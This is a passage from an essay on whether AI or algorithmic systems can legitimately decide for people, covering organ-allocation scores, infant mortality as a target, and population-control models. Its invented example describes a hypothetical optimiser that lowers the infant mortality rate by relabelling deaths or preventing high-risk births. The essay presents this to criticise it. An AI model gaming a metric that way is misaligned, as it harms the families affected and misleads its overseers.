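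The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Estlund is too hard on experts, and points out that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agrees and accepts that some bosses can be legitimate, but denies that "because I know best" is enough to make them so. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that it is a far better answer than "because there are more of us". Other critics say that reasonable people object to democracy too, so a strict test of acceptability would leave nobody with authority. This objection has some force, but voting requires less of the losers than rule by experts does, because they needn't accept that anyone else is wiser than they are.

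Estlund thinks accuracy matters. If democracy were valuable only for giving everyone an equal chance to affect the result, tossing a coin would do as well. He compares a democratic decision to a jury's verdict, which binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, though they needn't be the most accurate method available. On this view, a legislature could adopt a scoring system because it is accurate, and the system's results could then bind people, within limits, even when they were mistaken. The authority would come from the legislature, which could withdraw it.

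### Why a correct moral view would not be enough

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, an AI might one day discover what is good for people, and an optimiser might say that objections from people who are mistaken about it no longer matter.

Estlund accepts that there are moral truths, at least in the minimal sense that some things really are unjust. But he thinks one of these truths may be that power over people needs a justification acceptable from many points of view, including some false ones. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, he says, that alone wouldn't entitle anyone to coerce atheists on Catholic grounds. If Estlund is right, an AI that knew every moral truth would also know that it had no permission to impose the others.

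A realist who replies that good outcomes are enough to justify power is defending a particular moral theory, and realism alone gives her no reason to prefer it to Estlund's. Rejecting realism doesn't help the critics of machine authority either, because if nothing is really wrong, then it isn't really wrong to impose a formula on people.

There is also a practical problem. In a passage that Estlund uses as an epigraph, John Stuart Mill wrote that the wiser of two people has a claim to more influence, but that it is hard to find out which is wiser. Citizens with two AI systems that disagreed about morality would have the same difficulty, and they couldn't resolve it by asking either system.

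### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best support for the second premise, though in a narrower form. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his "service conception", authorities are there to serve the people they direct. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

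- **Normal justification:** the person would act better on reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- **Independence:** on this matter, it is better to act on those reasons than to decide for oneself.

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that tells her how much insulin to inject. She already has good reason to keep her blood sugar in a safe range, she does so more often when she follows the app than when she relies on her own estimates, and she doesn't care about working out the dose herself. The app seems to meet both conditions. If she followed it only when it agreed with her own estimate, she would lose the benefit, which is why Raz says that an authority's directive should replace the reasons behind it instead of being weighed alongside them. He also says that directives should rest on reasons that already apply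 to the person, so an app that cut her doses to save her insurer money would not have this authority over her.

Raz's two conditions don't obviously require the authority to be human, but they do keep a machine's authority narrow. The app might have authority over this woman's insulin but not over her diet, and none over an endocrinologist who calculates doses better than it does. Raz also accepts that the conditions aren't always sufficient.

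He adds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that they always can. Sometimes "acting better on one's reasons" is too vague to test. The diabetic woman can check her blood sugar the next morning, but someone who moved to another city on an app's advice may never know whether moving was the better choice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises the harder case of a system so much more capable than people that they can't evaluate it independently. Such a system might satisfy Raz's first condition without anyone being able to tell. People could still check some of its results, such as whether fewer patients died, but they would have to rely on the system's own assessment of whether lives were going better.

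### Deciding for oneself

Placani illustrates the independence condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in the toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. But if deciding for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might lack authority over her, even if it decided well.

Mill explains why some decisions matter in this way. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that human nature is "not a machine to be built after a model" but more like a tree, which has to grow from the inside. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* takes this to mean that directing one's own life is part of flourishing, so someone whose choices were all made for her by a system, even correctly, would still miss part of it. This is persuasive about marriage or religion but less so about insulin, because few people grow by calculating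 doses, and someone who stays alive has longer to direct her own life. Cosmos Institute accepts tools that extend a person's deliberation, such as maps, and objects to those that replace it.

Mill also gave the classic argument against paternalism. He held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and wants to take the risk, the officer should only warn him. Philosophers call the first kind of interference soft paternalism, and they call overriding an informed choice hard paternalism. A pill dispenser that pauses to warn a patient about a dangerous combination of drugs is at most softly paternalistic, but staying locked after she has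 understood the warning would be hard paternalism.

Having children seems a clear case for the independence condition. A pregnancy takes place in somebody's body, and raising a child shapes the parents' lives for decades. A couple's reasons for or against having children also depend heavily on what they want. There may be no correct number of children for them apart from the number they choose, in which case an authority can't help them find it before they choose.

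Some decisions connected with birth do meet the independence condition. A woman who has decided to conceive, for example, can sensibly leave the dose of folic acid to experts. Other cases are harder. Two people who both carry the gene for a fatal childhood disease may care a great deal about both deciding well and deciding for themselves, and Placani points out that people may be unable to weigh these values against each other. But if nobody can show that deciding well matters more, nobody has shown that the condition is met, and the choice should stay with the couple.

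Mill himself didn't think of having children as a private matter. He defended laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. Few liberals would defend such laws now, but he was right that a child is another person, and the independence condition protects only the people choosing. This is a good reason for laws about how parents treat their children, but a much weaker reason to let anyone else decide how many children they have.

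### Rule by algorithm and the duty to explain

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", could make public decisions less legitimate even while making them more accurate, because people could no longer understand the decisions or take a meaningful part in them. He doubts that resisting such systems or helping people keep up with them would fully solve this problem. Fixing an algorithm's errors or biases wouldn't solve it either, and greater accuracy might make it worse by making the system harder to give up.

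Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern with such systems owe some explanations to the whole community as well as to the person a decision affects. In his view, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether they are governed legitimately and with proper authority, and they can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions. Telling a patient that she came fourth on the list wouldn't be enough, because the public would also need to know who chose the outcome that the score predicts, what gave them the right to choose it, and whether hospitals follow the score.

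Complexity is therefore only part of the problem. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a defect in legitimacy but doesn't require that anyone be able to analyse every output in detail, as long as people can get reasons or a credible substitute for them. An independent audit might be such a substitute. A complicated rule might pass Lazar's test if officials had defended and tested it in public, but even a simple rule would fail if they had chosen it in secret.

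### A fair procedure in place of an agreed theory

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied American health insurers that refused to pay for some treatments. They thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to ration care, so they looked for a procedure whose results the losers could accept as fair. They called it "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions:

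- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that decision-makers keep to the other three.

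Software can make publicity easier, because officials can publish a formula more readily than a committee's impressions. Appeal is harder to automate because it requires someone with the power to change the result. Automation can also leave out relevant considerations. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that it favours utilitarian considerations because they are easier to calculate. They suggest that no committee would want to set the exact penalty for a patient who drank. The question of whether drinking should count may then disappear without anyone deciding that it is irrelevant. They don't necessarily oppose utilitarian rules, but think a democratic process should choose them.

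The four conditions don't always pick out one answer. A ministry could publish respectable reasons for discounting future health or for not discounting it, and its choice could determine whether it saved the newborns or the 30-year-olds. Somebody also has to decide who counts as fair-minded, much as somebody has to decide which points of view are "qualified" in Estlund's account.

### Ten years to change a kidney rule

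David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a long attempt to make a medical algorithm in public. In the early 2000s, the United States allocated kidneys from deceased donors largely by time on the waiting list. This disadvantaged patients whose doctors referred them late, who were disproportionately Black, because they joined the list late and lost years of credit. The rule also gave some long-lasting kidneys to people with only a few years to live, while some younger patients had to queue again because the kidneys they got wore out.

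Experts working for the national transplant network proposed allocating kidneys with much more weight on the years of life each patient would gain. Critics objected that this would move many kidneys from older people to younger ones, and that predictions about individuals were too uncertain. A later plan to match donors and recipients by age failed after federal officials warned that it might break age discrimination law.

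The rule that took effect in December 2014 gives predicted survival a smaller role. The fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still matters a lot for the rest, but it now runs from the start of dialysis if that came before the patient joined the list. Public argument therefore changed the objective as well as the details, by turning a quantity that experts had wanted to maximise into one consideration among several. However, the people who attended hearings weren't a representative sample, and lawyers and officials also shaped the result.

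Narayanan and colleagues credit the process with uncovering flaws the developers hadn't anticipated and with making the system more legitimate. They also point out that it took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place. The network forecast that the new rule would add more than 8,000 years of life from each year's transplants. If that was right, finishing two years earlier would have added more than 16,000 years of life.

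An optimiser can fairly count those years against the process. But imposing the first proposal might have led to lawsuits, and a transplant system depends on the public's willingness to donate. It may be better to decide the parts of a reform separately. The change to how waiting time was counted didn't depend on settling the argument about survival, so it could perhaps have come years earlier.

### Doctors and officials on the same tests

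Optimisers can also reply that people have seldom met these standards. Narayanan and colleagues say that individual physicians traditionally made transplant decisions without much formal reasoning or accountability. Seattle's dialysis committee, which worked without a formula, would have failed the publicity condition. A surgeon may not fully know why she passed over a patient, so a standard that disqualifies software for being opaque would also disqualify a good deal of medicine.

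This is a good answer to anyone who compares a real algorithm with an ideal committee, but it doesn't show that the algorithm passes. A national score also gives the same result in every hospital, so one bad assumption affects everybody, whereas a patient who distrusts one surgeon can try another. But inspectors can test a score on thousands of invented patients to see whom it favours, which they can't do with a surgeon, and a single correction can fix it everywhere.

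A surgeon can lose her licence, and voters can remove a minister. Neither sanction works on software, so a person or public body has to answer for what the software does. Having a human sign off each result doesn't provide that accountability if she has no time to read the file or no power to disagree.

### Advice, organs and births

Suppose a chat assistant tells the woman of 74 that surgery would probably give her several good years, and she declines. Estlund separates authority, the power to give people duties by commanding them, from legitimacy, which makes it permissible to enforce the commands. Because she can ignore the assistant's advice, the assistant needs neither authority nor legitimacy to give it. The advice should be accurate and make clear what the assistant can't predict. She may even choose to follow it without checking, as the diabetic woman does, if she has good evidence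 that it is better than her own judgment.

An AI's advice becomes harder to ignore if a patient's insurer raises her premium when she refuses it, or if her doctor treats the refusal as a sign of confusion. Product design can have a similar effect, because a right to ignore advice is of little use to someone who never sees the alternatives. The Cosmos Institute argues that people can resist a single nudge, such as a salad bar at the front of a canteen, but not a constant stream of personalised ones.

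A published rule for allocating scarce organs is different because the patients it ranks low may die. Letting users define flourishing for themselves can't settle who gets a liver. The independence condition doesn't rule out such a rule, since no patient has a claim to decide for herself who gets the liver. The rule isn't paternalistic either, because it denies her the liver for another patient's sake. It can be legitimate if a public body adopts it after giving people a real chance to object, publishes its reasons, hears appeals and answers to a regulator or court. The authority then belongs to that body, not to the software that applies the rule.

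The UK's liver score falls short on this test, however many lives it saves. A patient whose case Narayanan and colleagues describe found that doctors couldn't override the score and that there was no appeals process. An appeal could let a patient show that her data are wrong, or that the rule disadvantages a whole group for reasons nobody has defended, without letting her jump the queue.

Suppose a government's AI calculates the best birth rate for the country and gives each district a quota, much as China's planners did without AI. Its forecasts about pensions and schools might be accurate, but what is best for the country may not be best for a particular couple. On Raz's view, an authority has to work from reasons that already apply to the couple. They may have some reason to care about other people's pensions, but hardly enough to settle whether they have a second child. The independence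 condition also protects this kind of decision.

Better procedure wouldn't make the quota legitimate. The government could publish it, give its reasons, hear appeals and appoint inspectors, but the decision would still be the couple's to make. Daniels and Sabin's conditions cover how a body should make the decisions it is entitled to make, but not which decisions those are. A majority vote wouldn't be enough either, because even Estlund thinks that unjust laws bind people only within limits.

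Much depends on how the government uses the number. A ministry can use a forecast of births to decide how many midwives to train without binding any couple. Child benefit and free contraception give people more options, and they can still refuse. Fines and compulsory sterilisation take the decision away from them. But a target can turn an offer into pressure, because a local official whose promotion depends on the birth rate has a reason to keep pushing people who refuse.

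## What infant mortality measures and what it leaves out

A target for births is controversial partly because people disagree about how many children there should be. A target for infant deaths looks much safer, since almost nobody thinks it is good for babies to die. If any welfare metric can guide moral reasoning without bringing in a moral view, it is probably infant mortality.

The infant mortality rate (IMR) is the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born alive in the same period:

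$$\text{IMR} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{infant deaths}}{\text{live births}}$$

The American infant mortality rate in 2020 was 5.4 deaths per 1,000 live births, higher than in almost every other developed country, according to *Vital Signs for Pediatric Health*, a paper for the US National Academy of Medicine.

### How it became a measure of a whole society

In 1900 about 15% of babies born in England and Wales died within a year, many of them from diarrhoea caught from dirty milk or water. Arthur Newsholme, the chief medical officer at the Local Government Board, wrote in 1910 that infant mortality was "the most sensitive index we possess of social welfare". A baby's survival depends on its mother's health, the family's income, the water supply and the drains, so a problem with any of them tends to raise infant mortality.

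Development economists took up infant mortality as a measure in the 1970s, when they wanted an alternative to national income, which can rise while most people stay poor. Morris David Morris's Physical Quality of Life Index averaged infant mortality, literacy and life expectancy at age one. He started at one to avoid counting infant deaths twice. The later Human Development Index includes infant deaths only through life expectancy at birth. But the infant mortality rate remained in official use, and Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) point out in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country’s Health* that at least two of the United Nations' eight Millennium Development Goals referred to it directly.

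Amartya Sen's *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998) makes the best-known economic argument for tracking death rates. Sen thought they could reveal failures that don't show up in income figures, because people value survival for its own sake and it depends on health care and how evenly food is shared, as well as on income. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose fastest in the decades of the two world wars, when there was less to buy but the government shared it out more equally. Black American men were far richer than men in the Indian state of Kerala but less likely to reach old age. But Sen was writing about deaths at all ages, so his argument supports using infant mortality only to the extent that it rises and falls with mortality at other ages.

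The rate also has practical advantages. A clerk can calculate it from birth and death certificates, without a census or a survey. It has no disability weights or discount rate to dispute, because every infant death counts as one. It also responds quickly to changes in living conditions, because an infant's death mostly reflects conditions in the previous two years, while a death at 70 may reflect smoking or poverty decades earlier.

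The official Soviet infant mortality rate rose from 22.9 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing it. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd took the rise as a sign that the Soviet system was failing, while many Western observers thought it was stable. Better recording of deaths probably explains part of the rise, which makes it ambiguous evidence for Todd's conclusion.

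### How well it tracks everyone else's health

Some critics feared that governments focused on infant mortality would neglect everyone older. In 2003 Daniel Reidpath and Pascale Allotey tested whether infant mortality was a poor guide to the health of whole populations. Using 1997 figures for 180 countries, they compared it with disability-adjusted life expectancy, the World Health Organization's estimate of how many years of good health a newborn could expect. Countries with higher infant mortality had shorter healthy life expectancy, and the two measures were closely related ($r = 0.91$). In the countries with the lowest infant mortality, healthy life expectancy was even higher than the trend predicted, so there was little sign that they had neglected the rest of their populations.

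They concluded that a poor country could reasonably rely on the infant mortality rate and save the cost of the fuller measure. In *The relevance of population health indicators*, Robine agrees that it is fair to ask whether the infant rate is enough, since it is easy to calculate and understand while the fuller measure is neither.

This is good evidence, but the correlation between infant mortality and life expectancy partly reflects how the figures are calculated. Life expectancy at birth includes infant deaths in the average. In a country where everyone who survives infancy lives to 70, raising infant mortality from 5 to 100 deaths per 1,000 live births would cut life expectancy from about 69.7 to 63, even if adults were just as healthy as before. Statisticians also lacked reliable records of adult deaths in many poor countries and often estimated them from child mortality, which produces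 some of the correlation.

A correlation across 180 countries also depends heavily on the gap between the richest and the poorest, so it is less helpful for comparing similar countries. Around the year 2000, nine countries had infant mortality rates between 6 and 7 per 1,000 live births, but their life expectancies ranged from 71 to 80 years, a wider gap than the one between Japan and Colombia today. The share of life expectancy lost to ill health ranged from 10 to 15% across them.

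Infant and adult mortality can move in opposite directions. In sub-Saharan Africa, infant mortality fell by 17% over about a decade, while AIDS raised the chance of dying between 15 and 60 by 37%. A planner who watched only the infant rate would have thought that health was improving during the epidemic.

The meaning of the rate has also changed since Newsholme's time. The leading causes of infant death in the United States are now congenital malformations and the effects of being born too early or too small, which have little to do with drainage. Poverty still matters. *Inequality as a Powerful Predictor of Infant and Maternal Mortality* (Ruiz, Nuhu and colleagues, 2015) describes a country's level of human development as a strong predictor of infant deaths. *Vital Signs for Pediatric Health* reports that Black American infants died at over twice the rate of white infants between 1950 and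 2007.

Even an accurate infant mortality rate counts only deaths before the first birthday. It doesn't show whether the survivors are healthy or whether their mothers lived, and it can't explain why Japan, where very few babies die, ranks near the bottom of the Global Flourishing Study.

The infant mortality rate is also unreliable for small places. A district with 1,000 births a year and a true rate of 5 per 1,000 would average five deaths a year, but chance alone would make the count vary between two and eight in about nine years out of ten. If an official rewarded hospitals for the change since last year, the rewards would depend mostly on luck.

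### An invented example

In this made-up example, a country has 100,000 live births in a year. Of these, 2,000 are high-risk, and 200 of those babies die. Another 294 die among the remaining 98,000. The infant mortality rate is 4.94 deaths per 1,000 live births, and the government asks an AI system to lower it. The table shows three ways to do so.

| What happens | Live births | Infant deaths | Rate |
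|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100,000 | 494 | 4.94 |
| Better care saves 100 high-risk babies | 100,000 | 394 | 3.94 |
| Hospitals record 100 of the deaths as stillbirths | 99,900 | 394 | 3.94 |
| None of the 2,000 high-risk births takes place | 98,000 | 294 | 3.00 |

Better care saves 100 children. Recording deaths as stillbirths produces the same rate to two decimal places but saves nobody. Preventing the 2,000 high-risk births produces the lowest rate, so an optimiser minimising only the rate would choose that option, even though 1,800 of those babies would have survived.

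The last result, a rate of 3.00, could come about in very different ways. Women who didn't want to be pregnant might have obtained contraception, couples might have chosen to end pregnancies after a diagnosis, or officials might have sterilised people against their will.

The optimiser would also have the same incentive with other groups, because preventing births in any group with an above-average infant death rate lowers the average. It could move from one such group to the next until only the mothers whose babies were least likely to die had children. In the United States, it would soon reach Black women, whose babies die at an above-average rate.

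Real improvements can also raise the rate. Suppose obstetricians in the same country learn to deliver 500 babies alive who would otherwise have been stillborn, and 300 of them survive. There are now 100,500 live births and 694 infant deaths, so the rate rises to 6.91. A minister who had promised to lower the rate would have to explain the increase, even though 300 more children are alive.

Most people could easily rank these outcomes. They would prefer saving babies to falsifying records, and they would want to know whether the women had a choice. But they would be relying on their own views about honesty, consent and the value of a life, which the rate does not measure.

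### What counts as a live birth

The second row of the table needn't involve fraud, because countries define stillbirth and infant death differently. The World Health Organization counts any baby who breathes or shows another sign of life as a live birth, however short the pregnancy, so a baby born at 22 weeks who breathes for ten minutes is both a live birth and an infant death. The old Soviet definition excluded babies born before 28 weeks who died within a week from both counts.

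Critics of international rankings, including the Hoover Institution in an essay on America's poor position, argue that such differences make the United States look worse than it is. The essay cites Wilco Graafmans's finding that differences in terminology alone made the rates reported by twelve European countries vary by 14 to 40%, and lowered reported infant mortality by as much as 17%. Belgium, France and Spain also commonly registered a baby as a live birth only if it survived for a set period.

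The essay also treats America's high rate of premature birth as a reason to distrust the comparison. This argument is less convincing, because premature birth endangers babies even though it may not be the fault of hospitals, and a measure of a society's health should reflect that danger. In 2016 the economists Alice Chen, Emily Oster and Heidi Williams compared American records with Austrian and Finnish ones. They found that differences in reporting the most premature births could explain up to 40% of the American disadvantage. Much of the rest came from a real excess of American deaths after the first month, mainly among children of less advantaged parents.

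### The dispute over Cuba

Between 2001 and 2011, Cuba's reported infant mortality was 18% lower than that of the United States, although American income per head was about ten times higher. In 2006, Richard Cooper and colleagues were among those who took Cuba as evidence that a poor country with a good public health strategy could match the results of much richer ones.

Gonzalez and Gilleskie doubt Cuba's infant mortality figures. They compared two kinds of death that have many of the same causes: late fetal deaths, which occur in the womb once the fetus weighs at least 500 grams, and early neonatal deaths, which occur in the first week after birth. Of the two, only early neonatal deaths count towards the IMR. In 24 European populations with comparable records for 2004, there were on average 1.84 late fetal deaths for each early neonatal death, and the ratio never went much above 3. Cuba's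 ratio was more than 6. It reported fewer early neonatal deaths than Germany or the Netherlands, but about three times the European average for late fetal deaths.

They suspect that Cuban doctors recorded many newborns' deaths as fetal deaths. To estimate how many, they assumed that Cuba had counted the two kinds correctly in total and had only divided them wrongly. If $P$ is the total and $r$ the true ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths, the number of early neonatal deaths is

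$$E = \frac{P}{1 + r}$$

Cuba reported 1,675 late fetal deaths and 271 early neonatal deaths, so $P = 1{,}946$. If $r$ is the European average of 1.84, $E$ is 685, which is 414 more early neonatal deaths than Cuba reported. Adding those 414 to the official infant deaths raises the IMR from 5.79 to 9.04. When Gonzalez and Gilleskie instead predicted Cuba's ratio from its health spending, abortion rate and similar facts, they got an IMR of 10.11. Their estimates ranged from 7.45 to 12.31.

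These estimates are rough. The prediction is based on 22 European countries and explains only about a fifth of the variation among them. Gonzalez and Gilleskie admit that the data can't show why the ratio is so high. They consider whether Cuba might have counted late abortions as fetal deaths, which would also raise the ratio, but Cuba claims in its statistical yearbook to follow a definition that, as far as they know, excludes late abortions. A mistake in one year's figures is unlikely to be the explanation, because the ratio was above 4 every year from 1996 to 2012. They also cite the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld, who documented cases of underreporting in Cuba, where doctors were under pressure to meet targets.

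Defenders of the Cuban system could accept the correction and still claim some success, because a rate of 9 or 10 would be close to Costa Rica's and slightly better than the average for countries at a similar level of development. But they could no longer claim that Cuba had caught up with Europe.

The paper's main recommendation is to judge countries on infant and late fetal deaths together, so that no country can improve its figure by reclassifying deaths from one category to the other. The combined figure is about 19 per 1,000 live births for Cuba and about 9 for the European sample. This comparison doesn't depend on whether doctors misclassified deaths. If they did, more newborns died than Cuba reported, and if they didn't, a far larger share of pregnancies ended in late fetal death in Cuba than in Europe.

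The combined measure has its own cut-off, however, and a doctor could still exclude a loss at 23 weeks by recording it as one at 21. It also counts a stillbirth and the death of an eleven-month-old as equal losses, a value judgement that some bereaved parents would share and others wouldn't. The ordinary rate avoids that judgement only by giving stillbirths no weight.

### Infant deaths after abortion bans

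In September 2021 Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. The demographer Alison Gemmill and colleagues (2024) studied infant deaths once the pregnancies affected by the ban came to term. Axios' *Study links spike in infant deaths to Texas abortion ban* (2024) gives their main results. Infant deaths in Texas rose from 1,985 in 2021 to 2,240 in 2022. The infant mortality rate rose by 8.3% in Texas, compared with 2.2% in the rest of the country. Deaths from congenital anomalies rose by 22.9% in Texas but fell by about 3% elsewhere.

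The total is less certain than the headlines suggested. The researchers estimated 216 more deaths than expected between March and December 2022, but TechTarget's *Texas abortion ban linked to increases in infant, neonatal mortality* gives a 95% interval of −122 to 554, so the data were compatible with no increase. Michael New, a social scientist who opposes abortion, told Live Action, an anti-abortion group, that the Texas rate for 2022 was close to its average since 2007. That only partly answers the study, which compared Texas with what recent trends predicted. A state whose rate had been falling could return to its old average and still have more deaths than expected. Courthouse News reports that more than a dozen placebo tests found no similar pattern in any other state.

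A larger study by Gemmill and colleagues (2025) covered all 14 states that had banned abortion completely or from six weeks. In the months after the bans, the observed infant mortality rate was 6.26, against an expected 5.93. AJMC (2026) reports this as an increase of 5.6% (interval 2.4 to 8.7%), or 478 additional deaths. The interval excludes zero, but Texas dominates the result, so the evidence for any one smaller state is weaker.

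In the California Center for Population Research's *Prof. Alison Gemmill discusses her recent study*, Gemmill said that a large portion of the increase came from babies with fatal anomalies. Healio's *Infant mortality, fertility rates ‘higher than expected’ in states with abortion bans* (2025) reports that deaths from congenital anomalies rose by about 10.9% and deaths from other causes by 4.2%. For the overall rise to be 5.6%, anomalies must have accounted for about a fifth of expected deaths, and therefore about 40% of the additional deaths.

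Much of the increase seems to come from a change in who was born. The same team estimated that the bans led to about 22,180 additional births. If all 478 additional deaths were among those babies, about 22 in every 1,000 of them died. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) gives 24. Either figure is around four times the usual rate. High-risk births that abortion would have prevented now took place, which is the reverse of the last row of the invented table.

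Opponents of abortion interpret the figures differently. New argues in *Mainstream Media Mislead on Infant-Mortality-Rate Increase* (National Review) that the laws don't cause anomalies, and that many of these children also died before the bans but "were not counted as infant deaths" because they died by abortion. Ingrid Skop, an obstetrician at the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, makes the same point in *Pro-life laws aren’t driving surge in infant deaths, OB-GYN expert says* (Catholic World Report, 2024).

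New and Skop were responding to an earlier study, described in Ohio State University's *U.S. infant mortality increased 7% in months following Dobbs* (2024). (*Dobbs* is the 2022 Supreme Court decision that allowed states to ban abortion.) They complained that the study used national figures without separating states with bans from the others. That was fair, but the 2025 study does separate them. Skop also suggested that poverty or a lack of maternity care might explain higher mortality in states with bans. Both probably help explain why those states already had high rates. But they could explain the increase only if they had worsened there at about the time the bans began, and by more than in other states.

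The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than they seem to. New accepts that some pregnancies that would have ended in abortion now end in a newborn's death. He thinks a fetus has the moral standing of a child, so for him an abortion and an infant death are both deaths, and the ban has only caused some of them to be counted. On the same view, the bans also produced about 21,700 children who survived infancy. Someone who thinks early abortion ends no child's life will see 478 deaths that need not have happened, and thousands of women who continued pregnancies they might have chosen to end. The infant mortality rate leaves out both the survivors and the women.

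In Live Science's *US abortion bans have driven a surge in infant deaths, study finds*, Gemmill draws her own moral conclusion, calling the results a strong case for leaving abortion to a woman and her doctor. The results do show a harm from the bans that many legislators may not have considered, and the grief of parents whose newborn dies is bad on any view. But her conclusion also depends on a belief in reproductive autonomy. Somebody who holds that belief would presumably keep it if a ban had lowered infant mortality, and New would presumably still oppose abortion however far the rate rose. The rate can inform either argument, but each also needs a premise about the moral status of a fetus or a woman's right to decide.

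### A warning light and a target

The infant mortality rate is most useful as a sign that something has gone wrong and needs investigating. If it rises in one region while the definition of a live birth stays the same, babies are probably dying there of preventable causes. Investigators can check the water supply without first agreeing on a theory of well-being. They do have to assume that infant deaths are bad, but almost everyone accepts that.

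In Baltimore, for example, officials and local organisations responded to an infant mortality rate of 13.5 per 1,000 live births in 2009 with home visits, health education and community work. The rate had fallen to 9.7 by 2012, and *Vital Signs for Pediatric Health* reports that the gap between Black and white infants narrowed by almost 40%. Without a comparison city, nobody can be sure how much of the improvement the programme caused.

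The rate becomes a bad target when the people judged by it can change it without saving anyone. A hospital paid according to its infant mortality rate could earn more by sending the most dangerous pregnancies elsewhere, and a doctor whose career depended on the rate would have a reason to record a doubtful case as a stillbirth. Value capture could add to the problem if staff stopped noticing that the rate no longer tracked babies' survival. *Vital Signs for Pediatric Health* mentions adjusting the rate for how sick patients already were, a partial remedy that gives hospitals less reason to avoid them. But the adjustment depends on hospitals recording risks honestly, and they would gain by exaggerating them.

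Defenders of the rate reply that no sensible government would use it alone, and that companion measures would expose most manipulation. In the invented country, those measures would expose two of the three cases. If hospitals relabelled 100 deaths as stillbirths, stillbirths would rise by 100 and the combined total wouldn't change. If the high-risk births didn't take place, the number of births would fall by 2,000 and the death rate among the other babies would still be 3.00. Only better care would halve deaths in the high-risk group without adding to stillbirths. Gonzalez and Gilleskie questioned Cuba's infant mortality rate because the country's own published figures show a high ratio of fetal to newborn deaths.

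Measures of the mother's health belong on the list too. *US Abortion Bans and Pregnancy-Associated Mortality* puts maternal deaths in the United States at about 669 a year, and a mother's death doesn't affect the infant mortality rate unless her baby also dies. But companion measures can also be disputed. New cites a 35% fall in Texas's maternal mortality in 2022 to dispute a report of a large recent increase, and the choice of starting year matters because COVID-19 had raised maternal deaths in 2021.

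This defence works for an inspector who reads several figures side by side, but less well for an optimiser that needs a single score and must trade stillbirths against infant deaths. Designers could instead set limits, such as rejecting any plan that lowers infant mortality while stillbirths rise. A limit on how far births may fall would be harder to justify. It would stop the system from preventing births to improve its score, but it would also count against a clinic that gave women the contraception they had asked for, because counts of births and deaths don't show whether the women wanted fewer births.

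## Reproduction as a quantity to be controlled

An optimiser that lowers infant mortality by preventing births changes the birth rate only as a side effect. In the 1970s a few mathematicians treated the birth rate itself as the quantity to control. One of them, Song Jian, helped persuade the Chinese government to limit most couples to one or two children.

### Steering a population

Olsder and Strijbos (1975), in *Population Planning*, asked how a planner could move a country from one age profile (the number of people at each age) to another as quickly as possible. Their model ignores migration. People get older, die at known rates and are born at a rate the planner sets. If $p(t,r)$ is the number of people aged $r$ at time $t$, $\mu(r)$ the death rate at that age and $u(t)$ the birth rate, then

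$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial p}{\partial r} = -\mu(r)\,p, \qquad p(t,0) = u(t)$$

Under the first equation, this year's 30-year-olds become next year's 31-year-olds, minus those who die in between. The planner's choice enters through the second equation, which sets the number of newborns.

If the planner cares only about reaching the population she wants, she can simply set births at the level that would sustain it, then wait one lifetime for everyone born earlier to die. But a sudden drop in births could leave too few workers to support the old, so Olsder and Strijbos required people of working age to make up at least a fixed share of the population throughout.

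In their simplest example, which they admit isn't very realistic, everyone lives equally long and works for the first half of life, and workers must be at least a third of the population. One optimal plan halves births immediately, again after half a lifetime, and again after a full lifetime. If people lived for 80 years, the population would fall to an eighth of its original size in 160 years. Any plan that shrank the population further in that time would at some point leave workers below a third of the population.

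Olsder and Strijbos said they weren't concerned with the social and political problems of managing a population, and mentioned minimum fertility as a constraint they hadn't considered. They also said the method would work equally well for a population that was too small.

Song was a Chinese missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. Olsder recalls in Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* that Song visited his university in the spring of 1975. They ran out of things to say, so Olsder took him to the campus bar and described his group's work on population, which interested Song at once. They met again in 1978 at a congress on automatic control in Helsinki.

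In Song's version, the planner chooses the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. If $\beta(t)$ is that rate, the number of births is

$$u(t) = \beta(t)\int k(r)\,h(r)\,p(t,r)\,dr$$

where $k(r)$ is the share of people aged $r$ who are female and $h(r)$ describes how a woman's births are spread over her childbearing years. Once somebody has fixed $\beta$ for every year, a computer can project the population as far ahead as she likes.

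A Beijing newspaper published a set of these projections in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *China* reported them at the time:

| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 billion in 2000, 2.92 billion in 2050, 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2 | Peaks at 1.54 billion in 2052 |
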